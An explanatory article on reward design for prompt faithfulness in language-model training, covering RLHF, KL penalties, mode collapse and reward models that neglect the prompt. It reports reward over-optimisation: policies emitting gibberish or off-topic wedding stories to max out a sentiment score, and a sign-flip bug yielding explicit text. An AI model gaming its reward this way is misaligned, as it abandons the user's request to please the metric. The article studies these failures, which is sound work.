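# Reward design for prompt faithfulness and consistency in language model training

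## How rewards train a language model, and what it means to be faithful to a prompt

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that could follow a given text. After first training the model on large collections of writing, developers can adjust those probabilities with rewards. The model writes text, a scoring function grades it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers use this procedure to make models more helpful, better at mathematics or more cheerful. The procedure raises whatever the score measures. A score for cheerfulness alone does not distinguish a cheerful answer to the user's question from a cheerful answer to some other question, so training on it can produce text that scores well but ignores or contradicts what the user wrote. Reward design for prompt faithfulness is the attempt to choose scores that prevent this.

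### The training loop

A training step begins with a prompt, x, which the training program draws from a dataset. The prompt might be a question, a document with a request to summarise it, or the opening of a story. The model under training, called the policy (symbol π), then samples a response y with probability π(y | x). A reward function assigns the pair a number, r(x, y). Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters, and the cycle starts again with new prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. The change follows a simple rule at its core:

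change in parameters ∝ (how good y was) × (the direction that makes y more probable)

If the first factor is positive, y becomes more likely. If it is negative, y becomes less likely.

Two details of this loop matter for faithfulness. First, the reward usually applies to the response as a whole, so a long answer with one sentence that contradicts the prompt gets a single score, and the simpler algorithms use that score to make every word in the answer more likely or every word less likely. Second, although the notation r(x, y) includes the prompt x, the function doesn't have to use it, so a sentiment classifier that reads only the response y is a valid reward.

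In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, Wu (2025) divides the sources of reward into human feedback and automated feedback. Automated feedback can come from fixed rules (for example, checking the final answer against a reference answer), other language models acting as judges, knowledge bases, and tools such as compilers.

### Reward models and human comparisons

When no rule can express what developers want, they train a second model to predict what people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) laid out the pipeline that later work adapted. The researchers asked labellers to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, because they had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores.

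Most later work uses pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If y⁺ is the response the labeller chose and y⁻ the one the labeller rejected, then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the reward model trains by minimising

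loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A reward model that scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one predicts an 88% chance of that choice, and its loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points below the rejected one, the loss is about 2.13. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the assumption a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's reward doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore determines how responses to the same prompt rank against each other, but not whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another.

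The labels are noisy. In four-way comparisons, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time.

### The KL penalty

Left to itself, a policy will chase the reward into strange text. The usual restraint is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and a charge for departing from it. The policy then trains on

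R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

If the policy produces a response ten times as often as the reference model would, the penalty for that response is 2.3β. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

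Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the KL term: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason. In their experiments on continuing book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style, they asked labellers to evaluate style and chose to "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality". Staying on the subject was therefore part of the task, but they left it out of the labellers' instructions and counted on the policy to keep the reference model's tendency to do so.

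This protection is indirect and limited. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that bounds the damage from a flawed reward by restricting how far the policy moves, without correcting the reward itself.

Many developers have also stopped using the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that the 2026 training recipe for the Chinese model GLM-5 removes it and that the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no reference model. He notes that a policy learning from its own samples tends to stay fairly near its starting point even without it, and that rewards which verify an answer are much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models. Still, if a team drops the penalty and also leaves relevance out of the reward, nothing in the training objective explicitly keeps responses on the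 subject.

### Four ways to use a reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict how much reward the policy will get. It then raises the probability of choices that earned more than predicted. To keep each update small, it stops moving a choice's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range around 1.

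Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 responses per question and set β at 0.04. If the reward doesn't measure relevance, an off-topic response gets the same advantage as an on-topic one with the same reward.

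Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and trains on the comparison pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward replaced by β times a log-ratio. The known optimum of the KL-penalised objective makes this substitution exact. DPO has no separate scoring function to redesign, so a developer who wants it to teach faithfulness has to build faithfulness into the preference pairs.

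In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses, the reward function scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change. Lambert observes that this method moves the output much less far from the reference model than PPO does. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

### The three parts of prompt faithfulness

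A response is faithful to its prompt if it stays on the prompt's subject (relevance), does not contradict what the prompt states (non-contradiction), and does what the prompt asks (compliance). Take this prompt:

"Continue this story in exactly two sentences, in the past tense. Mara's boat sank in the night, and she reached the island alone."

| Response | On the subject? | Free of contradiction? | Two sentences, past tense? |
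|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery opened at dawn and the whole street smelled of cinnamon. Everyone agreed it was the best morning of the year." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Mara and her brother steered the boat safely into harbour before midnight. They danced on deck until the sun came up." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Mara finds a spring of sweet water and laughs out loud!" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Mara found a spring of sweet water behind the dunes. By noon she had a fire going and was singing to herself." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

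All four are cheerful. A reward for cheerfulness has no reason to put the last one first, and the bakery might well win.

The parts overlap. The bakery text also fails to "continue this story", so a strict reader could count it as a compliance failure, and published classifications differ on this. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of model errors, puts a wrong subject in the same category as a wrong format, length or tone. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of errors in Arabic answers, gives nonsensical or irrelevant responses their own category. Only 1.5% of the faulty passages fell into it, against 27.4% for inconsistency with context, but these passages came from a single model answering factual questions, so the figure is weak evidence about a model just trained on a narrow reward. This section treats relevance separately because the bakery text would pass both a check on tense and sentence count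 and a check for contradictions.

A response can follow all, some or none of a prompt. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) breaks a query into separate requirements and counts a response as unfaithful if it misses any of them. Its example is a question about when Joe Biden took office and which opponent he defeated. The survey treats a reply that gives only the inauguration date, which meets one requirement, as a milder failure than a reply about Biden's nomination, which meets neither. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) sensibly counts departures only from explicit, non-malicious instructions, so under its definition a model that declines to help with a crime has not been unfaithful.

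### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Many rewards depend on non-contradiction, so it needs a more exact definition. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. It contradicts the other if they cannot both be true, and it is neutral if it does neither. The sentence "she reached the island alone" entails that Mara got to an island, contradicts the claim that her brother came ashore with her, and is neutral on whether she found a spring. An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide which of these three relations holds, and its output can serve as a reward.

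The story's opening is neutral towards every sentence of the bakery text because it leaves open whether a bakery opened somewhere at dawn. A penalty for contradiction would therefore not apply to this response, and a policy trained with such a penalty could always avoid it by changing the subject.

One fix is to require entailment, meaning that the prompt must support every claim in the response. This rules out the bakery, but it also rules out the good continuation, since Mara's spring and fire appear nowhere in the prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes unsupported claims from contradicted ones, with lack of support being the strictly weaker condition. The right standard depends on the task, because a summary should add nothing to its source, while a story or an answer to an open question has to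 add something. *HAD* accordingly counts unsupported information as an error only where the task requires strict adherence to the given context.

### Truth about the world and faithfulness of reasoning

Writers on language models often use the word "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that depart from the prompt. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source text, from factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge. A summary can have either one without the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, a passage states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this error is faithful but false, and correcting it to say that water is odourless would make the summary true but unfaithful.

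Confusing faithfulness with factual correctness causes measurable errors. Valjakka and colleagues collected human judgements of factual correctness on 900 answers from three models and compared them with automated labels, including those of seven language-model judges. When instructed to check whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, the judges tended to err by marking down correct answers that said more than the reference. Rewording the instructions to focus on factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model. A reward with the same flaw would teach a model to leave out true and useful detail, while rewarding truth when the task calls for faithfulness would teach it to correct documents that it should be summarising.

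Faithfulness has another meaning in research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. There, reasoning is faithful if the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, whether or not they follow the prompt. For example, a model might recall the answer to a well-known puzzle from its training data, then write a derivation that respects every detail of the prompt. That derivation would be unfaithful in this sense because it misdescribes where the answer came from.

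This is also different from reasoning that contradicts itself or reaches an answer its steps don't support, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classes as logical inconsistency. A reader can detect logical inconsistency from the text alone. A reward that compares the response with the prompt cannot show whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer, because that process is internal to the model.

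## Why rewarding one attribute lets the text leave its prompt

In their experiments on continuing book passages, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded style and relied on the KL penalty to control the subject matter. The experiments succeeded by the researchers' own measure. Two training runs without the intended reward and penalty also show how much the penalty mattered and where it gave no protection.

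### The style experiments

The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that the researchers had first fine-tuned on books. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy added 24 tokens, enough for a sentence or two. For each style, the researchers trained the reward model on 5,000 four-way comparisons. For sentiment, they asked labellers for "the most positive and happy continuation" and told them to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. Labellers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves, which may have introduced some preference for text that fits the excerpt.

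The researchers adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms.

They then tested the policies on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers judging each comparison. The majority preferred the sentiment policy to the original model 88% of the time, and the descriptive policy 86% of the time. The sentiment policy also won 77% of comparisons against a policy whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews. Raising the number of training comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 made no clear difference.

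These percentages are evidence about style. Ziegler and colleagues warn that evaluating a policy with the same pool of labellers that trained it shows only that the policy fits those labellers' judgements. Their sample continuations give some idea of whether the text also stays faithful to its prompt. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station where a constable is studying some papers. The sentiment policy has the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them", which is cheerful and still takes place in the police station. A descriptive sample follows its excerpt less clearly. The excerpt has a traveller, Ailia, looking behind her in case someone is following, and in the continuation a woman strides out of a door and down a street. The continuations are only 24 tokens long, which leaves little room to depart from the prompt, so they are weak evidence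 about longer texts.

The researchers also trained a policy on the review classifier's score with no KL penalty. Given three unrelated excerpts, one of them about an aircraft that had exploded, the policy wrote the same string each time, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. In a second run, the researchers added a bonus for randomness, and the policy produced slightly more varied gibberish with about the same score.

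The other failure came from a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest ratings while keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". This text was fluent, unlike the gibberish, but it had strayed just as far from its prompts, so staying close to natural language did not guarantee staying on the subject.

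### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution that explains both failures. For a single prompt x, training maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

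Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

If this replaces r(x, y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

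Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs in which the reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Real training runs end before reaching π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a smaller model by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. They found that their policy was still well below this optimum after two million training continuations, though more training closed most of the gap.

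Now suppose that the reward depends on the response alone, as a pure sentiment score does. The formula becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y) / β )

and the prompt x appears only in the first factor. All the influence that the prompt has on the trained policy comes through the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With a reward that ignores the prompt, their result is

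log[ π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

The first term on the right is the prompt's contribution, which is fixed, and the second is the reward's, which doubles whenever β halves. However strongly the prompt favours an on-topic response, a small enough β will let a higher-scoring response overtake it, as long as the reference model gives the higher-scoring one some probability. With no penalty, Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. When the reward ignores the prompt, that text is the same for every prompt, and Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish came very close to this.

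The prompt affects the reward's side of the formula only if it changes how much better one response scores than another. The review classifier scored the excerpt and the continuation together, but if a gloomy excerpt lowers the score of every continuation by the same amount, that amount cancels out in Z(x) and the optimal policy doesn't change. Scores from reward models trained on human comparisons can also depend too little on the prompt.

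### A funeral and a wedding

Suppose a story opens at a funeral, and there are only three ways to continue it. The mourners can grieve, a friend can console the widow, or the story can cut to a wedding. The reference model gives grief a probability of 0.90, consolation 0.0999 and the wedding 0.0001. A reward for cheerfulness gives them 0, 2 and 6. The formula then determines how often the optimal policy writes each one:

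| β | Grief | Consolation | Wedding | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.4% | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 71.9% | 4.80 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 6.00 | 9.2 |

At β = 1 the reward multiplies the wedding's weight by e⁶, or about 403, but the wedding started at a probability of one in ten thousand, so it only reaches 2.4%. At β = 0.5 the factor is e¹², or about 163,000, and the wedding dominates.

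The wedding's share rises abruptly as β falls, from 17% at β = 0.7 to 72% at β = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues note that two responses become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. The wedding therefore becomes more likely than grief when β falls below 6 / ln 9000, about 0.66, and more likely than consolation below 4 / ln 999, about 0.58. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

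The reward model in this example scores sentiment correctly. A wedding is more cheerful than consoling a widow, so a more accurate sentiment classifier would give the same result. The problem is that the reward doesn't measure whether the text follows the prompt.

### The wedding-party anecdote

Something like this reportedly happened at OpenAI while Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, worked there. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relays his account that researchers accidentally trained a GPT policy for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy ended up describing a wedding party. It usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once it ended the story it had been given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

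This anecdote is second-hand. The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further. The post illustrates the problem but gives no samples, no value of β and no count of how often the wedding appeared.

Christiano's explanation in the comments on the post was that the reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding therefore scored highest however the story began. He contrasted this with models trained on how well the completion answers the user's request, where different prompts make different completions score well. In the notation above, the sentiment reward was close to r(y), while a reward for answering the request has to be r(x, y).

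janus suggested that the section break might be a form of power-seeking, because breaking off the story frees the policy from the constraints of the earlier text. The formula provides a simpler possible explanation. Suppose the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance of turning directly from the funeral to a wedding, a 1-in-200 chance of a section break, and a 1-in-100 chance of a wedding scene after a break. The chance of reaching a wedding through a break is then 1 in 20,000, fifty times that of the direct turn, so a policy rewarded for weddings would mostly use the break.

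janus predicted that section breaks would be more common when no short, plausible transition to a wedding exists, and that they would also increase with further training. The formula supports the first prediction. On the second, it implies more weddings in total, but the share that arrive through a section break would rise only if the text after a break scored higher than the text after a gradual turn. That could well be so, since a break gets to the wedding sooner.

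### What the KL penalty preserves and what it costs

The penalty does protect topicality in one situation, when two responses earn the same reward. The reward term in the comparison is then zero, and the optimal policy keeps the responses in the same proportion as the reference model did. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for any value of β. Suppose the funeral scene allowed a fourth continuation in which the mourners laugh over an old story about the dead man, with a reference probability of 0.001 and the same reward of 6 as the wedding. The optimal policy would make it ten times as likely as the wedding. This may be why Ziegler and colleagues' constable smiled at his visitors and stayed at the police station, since the scene itself allowed a cheerful continuation.

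The same fact suggests a simple precaution, which is to stop increasing the reward once the text has enough of the attribute. If the cheerfulness reward in the three-way example were capped at 2, consolation and the wedding would receive the same reward, and consolation would remain 999 times as likely. At β = 0.25, the wedding's share would be about 0.1%, down from 99.99%. Korbak and colleagues describe a related approach for requirements that a text either meets or fails, such as containing no swear words. The target distribution then excludes the texts that fail and keeps the others in their original proportions. Neither approach helps when no on-topic text reaches the threshold. A cap also removes the incentive for any cheerfulness the developer wanted beyond it.

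When an off-topic response does get a higher reward, the KL penalty discourages it without ruling it out, and the penalty may be small. A policy that always cut to the wedding in the funeral example would have a KL divergence of −ln 0.0001, or 9.2 nats, which is below the target of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment. More generally, a divergence of 10 nats is enough to move all of a policy's probability onto a kind of text that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 attempts, while 6 nats is enough for text it would produce once in about 400.

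A longer text doesn't necessarily raise this price. A language model predicts each word from everything before it, including its own words, so

log π_ref(y | x) = Σ_t log π_ref( y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1} )

The reference model gives very low probability to the first words about a wedding when they follow text about a funeral. Once those words are written, it gives high probability to mentions of guests, music and speeches. The policy therefore incurs most of the penalty for diverging from the reference model at the change of subject, and can then write pages about the wedding with little further penalty.

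The penalty also lowers reward, since staying near the reference model almost always means giving some up, as Korbak and colleagues point out. In the table, the setting that mostly keeps the story at the funeral earns an average of 1.02 out of a possible 6. Some of the lost reward would have come from the shift from grief to consolation, which the developer wanted. The penalty discourages that shift along with the cut to the wedding because it measures only how unusual a text is, not how relevant it is.

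It is also unclear how much an explicit penalty adds to simply stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same KL distance from the reference model, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model used in training but no higher on the true reward it stood in for. Stopping at a chosen distance also limits drift, and PPO's small updates already limit how far the policy moves at each step.

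Best-of-n selection is a much stronger restraint. In the funeral example, with n = 16, the user would see a wedding only if one of the 16 samples contained one, which happens about 0.16% of the time. The drawback is that most users would get a consolation scene at best.

### Mode collapse

The wedding policy is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. A collapsed model may give nearly the same response every time it receives a particular prompt, or nearly the same response to different prompts. Only the second necessarily breaks faithfulness, because a model that always gives one good answer to each question is still answering the questions, though with less variety.

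Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward leads to collapse even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If one text is best, the objective penalises any probability the policy gives to the others. Christiano made the related point, in the comments on janus's post, that a standard reward scores one completion at a time, so it cannot favour variety across completions.

The KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better of two responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the reference model gave them equal probability. In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that a weak penalty, or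 equal rewards for all correct answers, tends to concentrate the target distribution on a single high-reward region. They find this with either direction of the KL divergence, regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

One experiment tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The optimal-policy formula would have kept the two numbers in their original proportion, so the runs that settled on 2 suggest that training can cause collapse beyond what the objective implies.

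Researchers have proposed changes to the objective that restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good response and adjust the rewards above it so that all good responses are equally likely under the optimal policy. In many runs with this method, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward. It argues that KL regularisation "merely opposes" this pressure, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Without a KL term, this makes outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards.

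These methods address lost variety but don't restore the prompt's influence. With a threshold of 2, the first method would make consolation and a wedding equally likely endings for the funeral story, so about half the stories would still end in a wedding. The second, without a KL term, would end 75% of them in a wedding. The first method works by cancelling the reference model's preference among high-scoring responses, but when the reward ignores the prompt, only this preference keeps the story at the funeral.

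### Evidence on whether rewards are the main cause

The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward learned from human comparisons, causes more collapse than other kinds of fine-tuning. Most of janus's post was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost identical answers to odd questions and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. janus at first attributed this to RLHF, then added a correction that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. The correction doesn't affect the wedding anecdote, which is about a different model.

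*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 follow-up by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, with text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The RLHF model did not concentrate its probability on 97, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more random than the fine-tuned ones. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty explains this, because it limits how far the policy's randomness can move from the reference model's. They cautioned that they had tried few prompts, and that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed an RLHF model with less varied and less well-calibrated predictions than its base model.

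Another problem, raised in a reply to the post, was that the researchers had measured randomness in the next token, which can be high even when every story ends at a wedding. A test for that kind of collapse has to compare whole texts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared whole texts. Using the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt at every stage of training and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

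| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (learned from the reasoning of two other models) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (learned from a broader mix of sources) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples and from DPO. The reinforcement learning stage removed little, although it had no KL penalty. This is good evidence that reward training does not cause all loss of variety. It is weaker evidence about single-attribute rewards, because the reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct versions mainly used rewards that a program could verify, and no reward favoured one kind of story. The loss could be large when the reward applied directly to the task. On a set of school mathematics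 problems, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's.

The story-writing results fit this reading. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the Think and Instruct versions. But a language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the absence of any reward for creative writing. Their diversity scores compare responses to the same prompt with each other, so a model could score well even if its stories left the prompt, for example by ending every funeral story with a different wedding.

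*RAGEN-2* (2026) directly measures the second kind of collapse in models that learn to act over several steps. It compares the probability the model assigns to a passage of its reasoning given each of 64 inputs, including the one that produced the passage. If the reasoning depends on its input, the passage should be more probable given its true source than given the others. If the model uses the same template for every input, this comparison identifies the source only at the chance rate of 1.56%.

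The experiments also complicate the case for the KL penalty. When all the responses to an input earn similar rewards, the model learns little from the reward, and regularising terms such as the KL penalty dominate the updates. *RAGEN-2* associates this condition with erratic training and with reasoning that no longer depends on the input. A stronger penalty would be a poor way to keep responses tied to the prompt in such runs, because they lack a reward that varies with how well each response fits the prompt.

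## Reward models that judge the response and neglect the prompt

A reward for cheerfulness ignores the prompt by design. Developers train reward models on human comparisons to score overall quality, and these models receive both the prompt and the response. They can still behave much like a single-attribute reward, because they can fit most comparison data without using the prompt.

### Why comparison data allow this

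Suppose a dataset contains the request "Explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old" and two answers, and the labeller prefers the one about plants eating sunlight to the one about the enzymes that fix carbon. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the reward gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) grows, and the model can widen this gap by learning either that simple language suits a five-year-old or that it is always better. To tell these apart, the model would need another example, such as the same two answers to a request from a biology student, with the opposite label.

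Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different examples in a preference dataset typically contain different pairs of responses, because there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold. The loss can therefore fall on all the examples even if the reward is close to r(y), a function of the response alone, like a pure sentiment score.

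*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) describes the problem in causal terms. A label can reflect how well each response serves the prompt, or artefacts of the responses themselves, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of the training pairs, a model that only counts words will be right 80% of the time. In the 700,000 comparisons used in the paper, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. When an artefact is perfectly correlated with quality, the data cannot show which of them produced the labels.

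### The prompt-swap test

Mao and colleagues checked for this by changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model that does well on common benchmarks, and two of the datasets used to train it. For each pair of responses, they computed the reward gap under the original prompt and then under other prompts sampled at random from the dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. If the model's preference had depended on how well each response addressed its prompt, the gaps should have shrunk towards zero, because neither response addresses an unrelated prompt.

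Some of this is reasonable, because a clear sentence is better than a garbled one whatever the question, and a good reward model should keep that preference when the prompt changes. But people's preferences between answers also depend on what they asked, and the test showed little sign of this in the model's choices. The model had already been trained on these comparisons, so the gaps between its scores may change less with the prompt here than they would on new data.

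### Adding responses from other prompts

The most direct fix is to train the reward model on mismatched prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has six responses, including its own chosen and rejected ones and four borrowed from two other prompts. They then label every possible pair. The prompt's own two responses keep their original label, either of them beats a borrowed response, and two borrowed responses tie.

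Six responses make 15 pairs, so each original comparison yields 14 new ones. Eight of these pair an original response with a borrowed one, which trains the model to prefer relevant responses. The other six pair two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties. They discourage preferences that ignore the prompt, since the longer of two off-topic responses should not score higher for its length.

Most of the new examples are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. The researchers therefore ran an ordinarily trained reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off target by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. These figures imply that the ordinary model was off by that much on about a third of the new examples it scored, either because it clearly preferred one of two borrowed responses or because it didn't favour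 the original response strongly enough.

They tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better response, so guessing gives 50%. With Google's Gemma-2-9b-it as the base model, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain was in the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

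Policies trained on the new reward model also did better. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language-model judge to compare a policy's answers with GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For a DPO policy, that win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Correcting for length alone may account for much of this improvement, since ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality and targets no other artefact, reached 48.3% in the same comparison. The policy reached 51.7% without the ties, so they added little.

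In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to candidate answers at random and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The repaired model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the borrowed responses effective. But they are crude negatives. Training on them would teach a reward model to score the bakery text below any continuation of Mara's shipwreck, but not to penalize the version in which her brother steers the boat safely home. That version stays on the subject, so the model could learn that it contradicts the prompt only from the original human labels.

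### Separating prompt-free from prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues leave the data as they are and change which examples the model learns from at each step. They first divide the reward into a prompt-related part, r₁, and a prompt-free part, r₂, that depends on the response alone:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on gaps, they divide the gap between two responses in the same way: Δr = Δr₁ + Δr₂. The prompt-related part should show no preference between the two responses until a prompt is given. They turn this into a condition on the average over prompts:

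average over x of σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂) ) = 1/2

Δr₂ is the amount to subtract from the gap so that the remainder, averaged over prompts, favours neither response. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so exactly one value satisfies the condition, and a binary search can find it without training another model.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10, and a pair of responses has a reward gap of 4 under its own prompt and 1 under each of two other prompts, all weighted equally. The search starts with the interval from −10 to 10 and tries the midpoint, 0. The average is 0.81, which is too high, so Δr₂ must be above 0. The next midpoint, 5, gives 0.10, which is too low, so Δr₂ must be below 5. Further halving gives a Δr₂ of about 1.84. The pair's gap of 4 therefore splits into a prompt-free part of 1.84 and a prompt-related part of 2.16.

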